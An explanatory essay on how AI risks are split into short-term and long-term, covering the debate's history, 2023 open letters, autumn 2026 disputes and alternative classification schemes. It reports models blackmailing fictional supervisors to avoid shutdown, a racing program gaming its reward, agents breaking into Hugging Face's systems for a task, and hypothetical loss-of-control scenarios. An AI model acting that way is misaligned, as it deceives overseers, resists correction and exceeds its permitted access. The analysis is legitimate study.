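# Short-term and long-term AI risks: what the distinction means and how far it rests on unpredictability

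## Where the split between short-term and long-term AI risks came from

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort them into short-term and long-term risks. Short-term risks come from AI systems that people use now or are about to use. For example, an employer might screen job applications with a program that learned from the firm's past hiring. If the firm hired few women, the program may score women lower, and a qualified applicant may lose an interview without learning why. Long-term risks are mostly those from systems much more advanced than today's. The usual example, which nobody has built, is a system that runs large parts of an economy or an army, pursues a goal its makers never intended, and defeats every attempt to correct it or switch it off.

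Writers use the labels loosely. Many prefer "near-term" to "short-term", and some call a risk long-term because its effects would last for generations, even if the system that causes it already exists. The labels also came to stand for two groups, who have argued for more than ten years about which dangers deserve money, research and laws.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and a forecast of AGI means little without one. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave a demanding definition in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023): a system that competes with the best humans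 at almost any task. Superintelligence is further off than AGI. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Seth Baum (2016) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described it as a computer smarter than humans across a wide range of cognitive domains.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also design new biochemical weapons. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) uses a computer racing game to illustrate how it might begin. The developers rewarded a program for collecting points, expecting it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting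 points instead. This was harmless in a game, but the fear is that a far more capable system with a badly chosen goal would gather resources to pursue that goal and prevent its own shutdown, because it could not reach the goal if it were switched off.

The racing program is good evidence for the start of that story, where the goal people state differs from the one they intend, but not for the claim that a system would resist correction. That claim rests on reasoning about systems nobody has built yet, and on simulations. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, mentions reports of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown.

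Two further terms describe the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm. Writers set different thresholds for "very large", so any figure for catastrophic risk needs to be given with the threshold used. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

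### The dispute over superintelligence

Worry about long-term AI risks is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Human-level machines did not arrive when Good and others expected them, and most researchers turned to programs for single tasks. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces the split between the two factions to that turn. From then on, mainstream researchers rejected grand predictions, and some feared they would lose respectability if they worked on advanced future AI.

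Interest in the subject revived in the mid-2010s. People began using deep learning, a method in which large networks of simple computing units learn from data, in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and projections about the distant future seemed less absurd. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about machines that might escape human control. The same year the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, summarized the split by writing that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on whether anyone can.

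The critics who followed gave different reasons for objecting to the worry about superintelligence. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, was concerned about people whom AI was already harming. In 2016 she called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to racially biased software for rating offenders in the United States, which led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued that the future was too uncertain to think about usefully, and compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another researcher, thought AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that AI could be worth attention even if it was that far away.

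Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and described what motivates each. Some futurists want to build a thinking machine, a long-standing goal of the field. Others have an ethical motive: if all lives count equally, so do future lives, and there may be vastly more of those than there are people alive now. On that view, even a small probability that AI kills everyone deserves attention, and the main competing priorities are nuclear war and climate change rather than biased software. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias also leads some futurists to treat today's racial bias as less important. Presentists, on his account, want to work on things they can build and test, and many remember earlier cycles of hype and disappointment.

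Baum proposed dividing people instead into "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its intellectual interest, and "societalists", who care what it does to society. The short-term and long-term camps each contain people of both kinds. He sided with the societalists and suggested three things they could do together whatever future they had in mind: change the norms of the profession so that more researchers care about consequences, do technical research that makes any AI safer, and write policy that gives governments expertise they will need later. His best example is the technical problem of preventing harmful side effects in a machine with some other purpose. Engineers want a military drone that kills terrorists without killing civilians, and they would want a superintelligence that trades shares without physically attacking anyone. In 2016 researchers had no general solution to either problem.

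Baum based his description of the camps on reading, observation and conversation, so it doesn't show how many people were in each. The regrouping works when one activity serves both purposes, but it doesn't settle whether a funder who can support only one project should choose an audit of welfare software or a study of superintelligence. Baum accepted that societalists would keep disagreeing about which effects matter most, and he regarded that as ordinary politics.

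In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the two sets of issues are connected and that treating them as separate is a mistake. Research directions, policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape what happens with much more advanced systems, so anyone worried about those systems has a reason to care about present work. People who work on privacy or algorithmic bias could, in turn, use the forecasting and contingency planning that the long-term side had developed. These connections give each side a reason to read the other's work, but they don't show that the same measures will serve both, and people who accept the whole argument could still disagree about which work to fund next.

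### Two public statements in 2023

The dispute spread beyond academia on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

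The letter's drafters put both kinds of danger into one paragraph, though the letter is often remembered as a warning about runaway machines. They asked whether people should let machines flood public life with propaganda and automate fulfilling jobs, and whether they should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans and risk losing control of civilization. Besides the pause, they called for audits, watermarks on synthetic content, and liability for harm. The first work cited in their notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, two of whom remain among the sharpest critics of warnings about human extinction.

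The letter still drew criticism, and by 31 March the Institute was publishing answers to people who asked whether it was feeding hype and whether it cared about present harms at all. Its staff replied that discrimination, misinformation, job losses and the concentration of economic power were "deeply concerning", and that work on these problems was compatible with work on AGI.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced a much shorter text in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed,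 but no leader of Meta did.

The sentence contains no mention of present harms and no request for a particular action, which helps explain why so many people could sign it. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers acknowledged in a preamble that people were already discussing a broad range of urgent risks, and wanted to make the most severe ones easier to talk about. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described misuse and misinformation as immediate risks that also needed attention. But newspapers were likely to quote only the sentence itself, which was about extinction.

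Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made the moral objection in a passage that Belshaw reproduces in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that AI systems already threatened or damaged the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. In her view, waiting for a threat that also reached the most privileged person in the world implied that harm to everyone else did not matter until then. In January 2024, Gebru looked back on the past year in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, a podcast episode from The Nation.

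Whittaker's argument applies most strongly to people who would delay action on present harms. It applies less to the Future of Life Institute, which joined the campaign group Encode Justice in an October 2023 letter asking for three US policies to address current and future harms together, much as Baum had hoped.

Governments became less interested in long-term risks before events revived concern about them. Existential risk was prominent at the international AI meetings of 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from it at the Paris summit in early 2025. Brookings welcomed the change that July, arguing that resources were limited and general intelligence seemed remote. It based that judgement on signs of slowing progress that were out of date within a year. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could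 be safe and the public supported it. More than 130,000 people signed the call.

### The quarrel in autumn 2026

Big Technology recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in pursuit of a testing goal. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and that days later Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. Altman and Musk backed him. On 3 October the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving gave about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because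 of smarter-than-human AI, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

The newsletter Big Technology called such figures guesswork with a percentage attached. They are personal judgements, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. That is a stronger reason to distrust the exact numbers than to dismiss the worry, and the newsletter accepted that the people voicing it were sincere.

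Much of the reply resembled arguments made in 2016. Lennard's (2026) *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* renewed Crawford's charge. Ng, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, also held to his earlier view, though he now named cybersecurity as a real threat and wanted engineers to work on it. But the best-known voices on the long-term side, who ten years earlier had been philosophers, physicists and a few celebrities, now included the heads of the companies building the systems, and critics questioned their motives. Goodman's (2026) *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* reports that Gebru called the companies' stance "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Sara Hooker, formerly of Google, argued in NDTV's *Extinction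 Not A Credible Risk* that a few large companies would decide who slows down and everyone else would have to accept it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports Bender's complaint that reporters treated people inside the industry as experts and labelled everyone else "sceptics".

Many people now fit neither camp. Franzen fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI agents act of their own volition, and adds that governments or criminals can do terrible damage with software that has no will of its own. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of a machine takeover are overblown and considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

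In November the magazine *WIRED* asked specialists what worried them about AI. According to Mediafax's Romanian report on their answers, *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Bengio also warned about concentrated power. He signed the extinction statement and LeCun thinks takeover fears are inflated, but they agree on this risk. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, complains that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She fears that operators will use today's unreliable models in nuclear systems and cause a catastrophic failure. This danger comes from present technology, but most people associate its scale with the long-term camp.

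Even so, the older positions persisted. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for years, told TVW that building it with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between states draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions. President Trump called concerns about AI a hoax.

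This history raises two questions. The first is what the distinction between short-term and long-term risk separates, given that a person can fear a catastrophe from software already on sale. The second is whether unpredictability should decide priorities. Ng cited the uncertainty of the future as a reason to set aside the risks of advanced AI, while the pause letter cited the unpredictability of the models as a reason to stop building larger ones.

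## What the labels "short-term" and "long-term" measure

A person who calls an AI risk "long-term" may mean that the harm lies decades away, that only a far more capable system could cause it, that nobody can be sure it will happen, or that it could kill a great many people. A risk can have any one of these properties without the others. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) tried to distinguish them in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They thought that people who study AI's effects on society relied too heavily on the two labels.

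### Four things under one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone found four dimensions in the way researchers used the labels:

- capability: how advanced the AI system in question is
- impacts: how far off the effects on society are
- certainty: how sure people are of the effects, and how well they understand them
- extremity: how large the effects are

Capability and time are both matters of degree, with many possible systems between today's and a superintelligence and many dates between next month and next century.

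If a writer defines the two labels by different dimensions, an issue can fit both labels or neither. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017) defines short-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, such as algorithmic bias and liability for driverless cars. It defines long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or far more strongly, when AI is much more advanced. Automated surveillance, another of its short-term examples, can meet both definitions, because people face it today and better AI could make it much worse. Other harms can meet neither. For example, children who learn to read with today's chatbots might have trouble concentrating as adults. Society isn't dealing with that problem now, and it would not take better AI to cause it.

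Brundage added that long-term issues would have very long-lasting consequences, a third criterion that Prunkl and Whittlestone left out when they quoted his definition. He called the distinction "not very solid" and acknowledged that advanced AI might arrive sooner than many people expected and that the worst economic effects might come after the safety problems.

Other definitions have the same fault. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* describes short-term challenges as immediate or imminent and longer-term concerns as less certain, so it contrasts a date with a degree of confidence. For extremity, Prunkl and Whittlestone quote only a description of long-term risks, as existential. None of the definitions they quote requires short-term risks to be small. But readers can easily assume that they are, and a serious present harm then looks minor because it is labelled "short-term".

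### Meanings and motives

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capability and impacts differently from certainty and extremity. "Near" and "long" are words about time, and here they can naturally refer to how far the technology has to develop or how far off its effects are. Capability and impacts are therefore possible meanings of the labels. Certainty and extremity have no direct connection with time, but they describe why someone might choose one topic over another. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, wrote in 2016 that, other things being equal, it was more interested in AI developments that would affect more people more deeply, which is a motive based on the size of the effects. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars reflects a motive based on certainty.

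How certain a risk is differs from how far off it is. If researchers proved that a particular design for a future system would resist being switched off, the risk from that design would become much more certain without the system being any closer to existing.

If "long-term" means "less certain", the claim that long-term risks are unpredictable is true by definition. Evidence can count for or against the claim only if "long-term" means something else, such as a more advanced system or a later date.

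In practice the dimensions overlap. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that anyone who wants to work on the largest possible harms may have to accept speculation, and they suspect that this tension between extreme problems and well-understood ones is a main reason the two camps formed. They also mention motives outside their four dimensions. Some people believe they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and others believe they should help the worst off first.

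Two researchers can therefore do the same work for different reasons. One may study biased software to help the people society treats worst, while her colleague studies it because he thinks advanced AI is too remote to plan for. Good evidence that advanced AI was close would give him a reason to change subject, but might not give her one. Someone who knew only that both work on "short-term" issues could not predict this difference.

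### How many people, and for how long

Prunkl and Whittlestone also mention how many people an issue affects and how long its consequences last, but neither is one of their four properties. They treat the number of people affected as part of extremity. Duration is harder to place, because effects "much further into the future" might begin late, or begin now and continue.

An older scale has a related problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a chart by Nick Bostrom that grades risks by severity and scope. Severity runs from barely noticeable, through endurable, to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Scope runs from one person to a region or group, the whole world, many generations, and almost all future generations. The scope axis counts people at the lower end and time at the upper end, so a harm that stays in one town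 for six generations has no place on it unless number and duration are given separate scales.

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order.

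### Four cases

The scores below are for four hypothetical cases. In the first, a welfare office uses a program that wrongly flags families in poor districts for fraud. Some lose their benefits and fall into debt, their children leave school early, and the effects last for decades. In the second, someone uses AI within the next five years to help make a pathogen, and releases it. In the third, an AI agent of the kind that exists today breaks into another organization's computers while working on a task. In the fourth, a company builds a superintelligent system in 2050 and people lose control of it. The scores are rough judgements, and a specialist might change some of them.

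| | Biased welfare algorithm | AI-assisted pandemic | Agent that breaks into an outside system | Superintelligence in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Today's, or older | Today's, or somewhat better | Today's | Far beyond today's |
| When the harm begins | Now | Within five years | Now | 2050 or later |
| Certainty | High for the wrong decisions, lower for effects decades later | Disputed | High that it can happen, lower on how much damage follows | Low |
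| Severity for those affected | Serious, seldom fatal | Illness or death | Usually endurable | Up to death or permanent loss of control |
| How long it lasts | Decades | Months to years, with some lasting damage | Days to months | Possibly for ever |
| People affected | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Millions or more | One organization and its users | Everyone |
| Label that fits | Neither | Neither | Short-term | Long-term |

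The welfare algorithm is short-term by capability and by the date the harm begins, but not by duration. A minister who labels it "short-term" may expect the harm to end when someone repairs the software, although the debts and the missed schooling will remain. The later effects are also less certain. An auditor can count this year's wrong decisions, but would struggle to show how much of a family's poverty in 2055 came from one of them. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present systems could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality, though they don't describe how this would happen. They worry that researchers neglect this question because they assume that only advanced systems have distant effects. People who care mainly about the far future might also reply that a few decades is short by their standards, so "lasting", like "catastrophic", needs to be defined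 with a number.

The pandemic resembles today's problems in its timing and technology, but its death toll is closer to what people fear from superintelligence. How certain this risk is remains in dispute. Chin cites one review that found no good evidence that publicly available language models significantly increase biological risk, and a later study that found recent models could give real guidance to someone trying to make a weapon. Chin sees a clearer danger when people combine language models with specialized biological design tools. A funder who supports "long-term" work to prevent mass death would miss this case if the staff took "long-term" to mean "far off".

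The break-in is short-term on almost every row. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July 2026, and people worried about superintelligence took a strong interest because they saw it as early evidence of how more capable agents might behave. Such an incident can cause only minor, brief damage and still provide evidence about a much larger danger, which a log will omit if it records only the label and the damage.

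Superintelligence fits the long-term label best, but even here the label depends on when it is applied. A system built in 2050 was 34 years away in 2016 and is 24 years away now. Etzioni considered risks more than 25 years away too remote to deserve attention. By that rule, the system stopped being too remote at some point in 2025, although neither its date nor its danger had changed.

### A survey about the wrong question

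Etzioni drew that line in an argument that shows how much confusion the labels can cause. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the wording and the results. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought it would be achieved. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never happen.

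Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity, though he had not asked them whether it was one. Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey.

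They pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on a date. He held that a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives could do enormous harm, and that people should start working on the problem well in advance. He had written that he was not claiming a breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict when one would come. He thought the experts in his surveys gave too little probability to late dates. Someone could therefore agree with Etzioni about when superintelligence would arrive and with Bostrom about how dangerous it would be.

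Bostrom had also asked researchers about danger. According to Dafoe and Russell, he surveyed the hundred most-cited people in the field, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance for humanity or an existential catastrophe. These were opinions, and "bad on balance" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, but they did address the relevant question. The two surveys hardly disagreed on dates. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Dafoe was a research associate, reported that his and Russell's detailed comparison found similar results. That analysis came from one side of the dispute, but the figures make it plausible. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level AI to become even 50 per cent likely, so most of them would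 presumably have put superintelligence more than 25 years away too.

Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning with ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades off. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks distant harms don't matter, but a weaker one to the worry that nothing useful can be done yet, since people already knew in 2016 which emissions to cut and had no comparable list for superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important it was to work on the problem at that time and whether such work could succeed. Etzioni could have asked the fellows which research would still be useful if superintelligence took another fifty years. In his published response, he apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that all three agreed on judging AI risk from data. He didn't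 address the point that the argument didn't depend on when superintelligence would arrive.

### Whether a third period helps

Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, proposed a way to settle the dispute between the people he calls presentists and futurists. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" holds that a period between the near and the long term matters from both points of view. Autonomous weapons are his clearest example. The AI of 2020 could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but later AI might, so a presentist who cares about civilian deaths has a reason to think about it. A futurist's reason is that the same weapons could contribute to an arms race towards much more advanced systems.

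Baum recognized that the hypothesis might fail because the middle period could be a "dead zone", too hard to foresee for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. He thought this more likely if human-level AI was very far away, because less of today's technology and politics would survive until it arrived.

Baum's results were mixed. The case was strongest for institutions, because they tend to last. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and it is still at work, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War. A body that governments create for today's AI problems could still be in place when much more advanced systems arrive. The case was weaker for cooperation between AI developers, because Baum doubted that states would accept strong international controls and could not tell whether developers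 would restrain themselves. For companies, he thought much depended on whether research towards human-level AI would pay for itself along the way, which he left open. He tested only whether the two camps ought to agree, given their stated values, and did not ask anyone in either camp.

Baum lists six ways to define the periods: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact or urgency. He defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that exists or that developers clearly know how to build, and long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. He mixed the two criteria deliberately, to match how people used the terms, but the resulting labels may not match the calendar. He gives the example of the American B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s and which the air force plans to fly through the 2050s. If engineers fitted one with targeting software from 2020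 and never replaced that software, "near-term" AI would be in use for more than thirty years. Human-level AI might arrive within a few years, and forecasts differ so widely that nobody can say how long the middle period will last.

Baum compared the effect of each period's AI on the society of the same period, and on that basis he supposed that the effects would grow over time. He saw merit in also counting the effects of today's AI on every later period, but he didn't do so. Counting those later effects would make the welfare algorithm look considerably more important.

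A third period is still useful for deciding what to study. University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. Its reasoning draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people find it hard to predict a technology's effects while it is new and hard to change them once they are obvious. At 5 to 15 years, researchers may be able to reason from present trends and still have time to act. Prunkl and Whittlestone made a similar case for studying the next five to ten years. Counted from 2020, that period began in 2025, but this does not harm a research agenda because researchers revise it every few years.

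A third period is much less useful for sorting risks. The welfare algorithm starts in the first period, and its effects may run through all three. The pandemic would fall in the first or second, depending on the cut-off, and be grouped with harms thousands of times smaller. Both cases are hard to place because the labels combine several scales, and dividing one of those scales further doesn't separate it from the others.

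### Sorting by cause

Chin describes six catastrophic AI risks by seven properties, none of which is time. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber attacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states that are racing to develop AI. The properties are whether anyone intends the harm; whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful; whether a person or an AI acts; whether one agent is involved or many; whether the causes form a straight chain or feed back on one another; whether outsiders suffer; and whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect.

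He also traces a path from a hazard, through an event, to the consequences. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model with biological skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. People can intervene at several points. For example, a developer can limit what the model can do, and a health service can slow the outbreak.

This helps most with the break-in. If a criminal directs the agent, the case belongs with Chin's cyber attacks, and the police should look for the criminal. If the agent breaks in on its own to finish a task, the case is closer to loss of control, because nobody intended an attack and an AI took the decisive step, even though the agent is far from superintelligent. Its developer then needs to change its training or restrict its access. Both cases are short-term and could do the same damage, but they need different responses,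 and the label "short-term" doesn't show that difference.

Chin's scheme has some inconsistencies and gaps. His discussion of gradual loss of control leaves open whether the AI is competent and whether the harm is direct, but his summary table gives a definite answer to both. He scores biological attacks as harming mainly people who are part of the activity, which is hard to reconcile with a pandemic. He acknowledges that his path to sudden loss of control comes from a fictional scenario. Because he assigns no probabilities or degrees of severity, nobody could set priorities from his table alone.

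Grey and Segerie use a simpler scheme that sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend) and systemic risks, which arise from the way AI spreads through society. They expect most real risks to combine several causes, and they grade severity separately. Neither scheme includes a date, so someone deciding what to do this year would need to add one.

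### What the two labels are still good for

Some researchers know of these criticisms and still use a two-way split. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) studies how African governments talk about AI, using 35 speeches and statements and the national strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. It cites Prunkl and Whittlestone's warning, then divides AI safety into "proximate" and "structural" risks. Proximate risks come from systems already in use, and include disinformation, surveillance and bias. Structural risks are longer-term, such as power becoming concentrated in a few companies or states, or advanced systems with goals that harm people.

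They keep the split because the two kinds of risk call for different institutions. A parliament can address disinformation through its own laws, but no African government can control the development of frontier models abroad, so these governments have to work through international agreements. They also found that most official discussion of safety concerned proximate risks, which they could not have shown without the distinction.

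The labels "short-term" and "long-term" mainly separate risks by who can act on them, and only loosely by when they occur. Iluobe and Selvan classify the concentration of power as structural and longer-term, yet they cite evidence that it is already happening. They present the division as an aid to thinking and say that neither kind of risk is more important than the other.

Brundage similarly used his labels to estimate, in 2017, that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, and he argued that the subject was therefore neglected. He needed some such division to make the estimate, but a rough one was enough. He also saw an advantage in working on present problems, because people can be surer that those problems are real and that their work is helping.

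For purposes like these, "short-term" works well enough, as long as nobody takes it to mean that a risk is small or will soon be over. "Long-term" needs more explanation. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask writers to say whether they mean a much more advanced system or effects far in the future. The example of the welfare algorithm suggests that writers should also say whether those effects start late or start now and last.

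## How present harms can build into long-term ones

Some AI risks fit neither the short-term nor the long-term label because no single system or event causes them. Ordinary AI systems that each do limited harm might together cause damage that lasts for generations, or an existential catastrophe. A country can usually recover from a large hack, a wave of layoffs or an election full of fake videos, but recovery is harder if these happen together and people no longer trust the authorities organizing it.

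### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts existential risks by the path to catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or does damage from which humanity cannot recover. Her main example is Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligence tasked with making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

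An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to absorb harm and recover, until a further event causes permanent collapse. The collapse may still be sudden, but a society in better condition would have survived the event that triggered it. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to cause harm.

She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. By then, propaganda tailored to each reader has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People cannot tell a real message from a friend from a fake one. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the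 richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. None of this has destroyed civilization. The collapse then goes as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI trading had already made unstable, crash.
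3. People riot. Years of disinformation have set them against one another, which slows every attempt to restore order.
4. Faults in AI systems that were minor in normal conditions get worse, and hospitals and communication networks begin to fail.
5. Governments are too busy at home to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Different kinds of harm build on one another by weakening the same capacity to recover. Engineers can normally restart a power grid if they can travel, talk to one another and buy parts. In the story, earlier harms have made all three harder, so a blackout that might have lasted days lasts long enough to cause the next failure.

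Researchers have evidence for some parts of this story. Kasirzadeh cites work on how small trading errors set off chains of automated responses in financial markets and how the failure of one power station spreads through a grid. But nobody has observed her five kinds of AI harm combining in this way. She presents the story as a thought experiment and calls for computer simulations to substantiate it. Simulations could show which assumptions lead to collapse, but researchers would still need data to test those assumptions.

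One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world within weeks, but trade and supply chains recovered, so it offers little support for the claim that such a collapse would be permanent.

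She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that monitors could watch for critical thresholds and early warning signs. However, she leaves setting those thresholds to later work, and without them an observer could not distinguish a society's lasting decline from a temporary setback.

### Gradual disempowerment

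*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people gradually lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, as AI replaces human labour and judgement. This could happen without a collapse, even while the economy booms. It could also happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each one does exactly what its user asks.

The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. One is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another is that institutions need human work, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without it. A government that gets most of its revenue from income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, even if its ministers care little about them. That reason would weaken if most of the revenue came from the profits of AI companies instead.

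In the economy, the process begins with competition, because a firm that has a person check every decision loses business to a faster rival that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and most people's spending comes from their wages. Once wages fall, companies have less reason to produce what people want. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early pay rises would not rule out a later collapse.

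Governments also depend on people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Rulers who know that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd have to be careful. Automated forces would remove that limit. A similar limit applies in culture, where an idea that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, such an idea could outlast the people it harmed.

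People might try to use one institution to correct another, for example by having a government tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

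The paper distinguishes two kinds of disempowerment. In the "relative" kind, people live comfortably but have little say over where society goes. In the "absolute" kind, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Chin charts the absolute kind as a short chain in which capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer pay for basic needs. He concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

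Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This supports the claim that a government's source of income affects how it treats people, but it doesn't show that disempowerment is inevitable. Norway built its institutions before it had oil, and it remained a democracy after becoming a major oil exporter. Rentier states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so the comparison tests only part of the argument.

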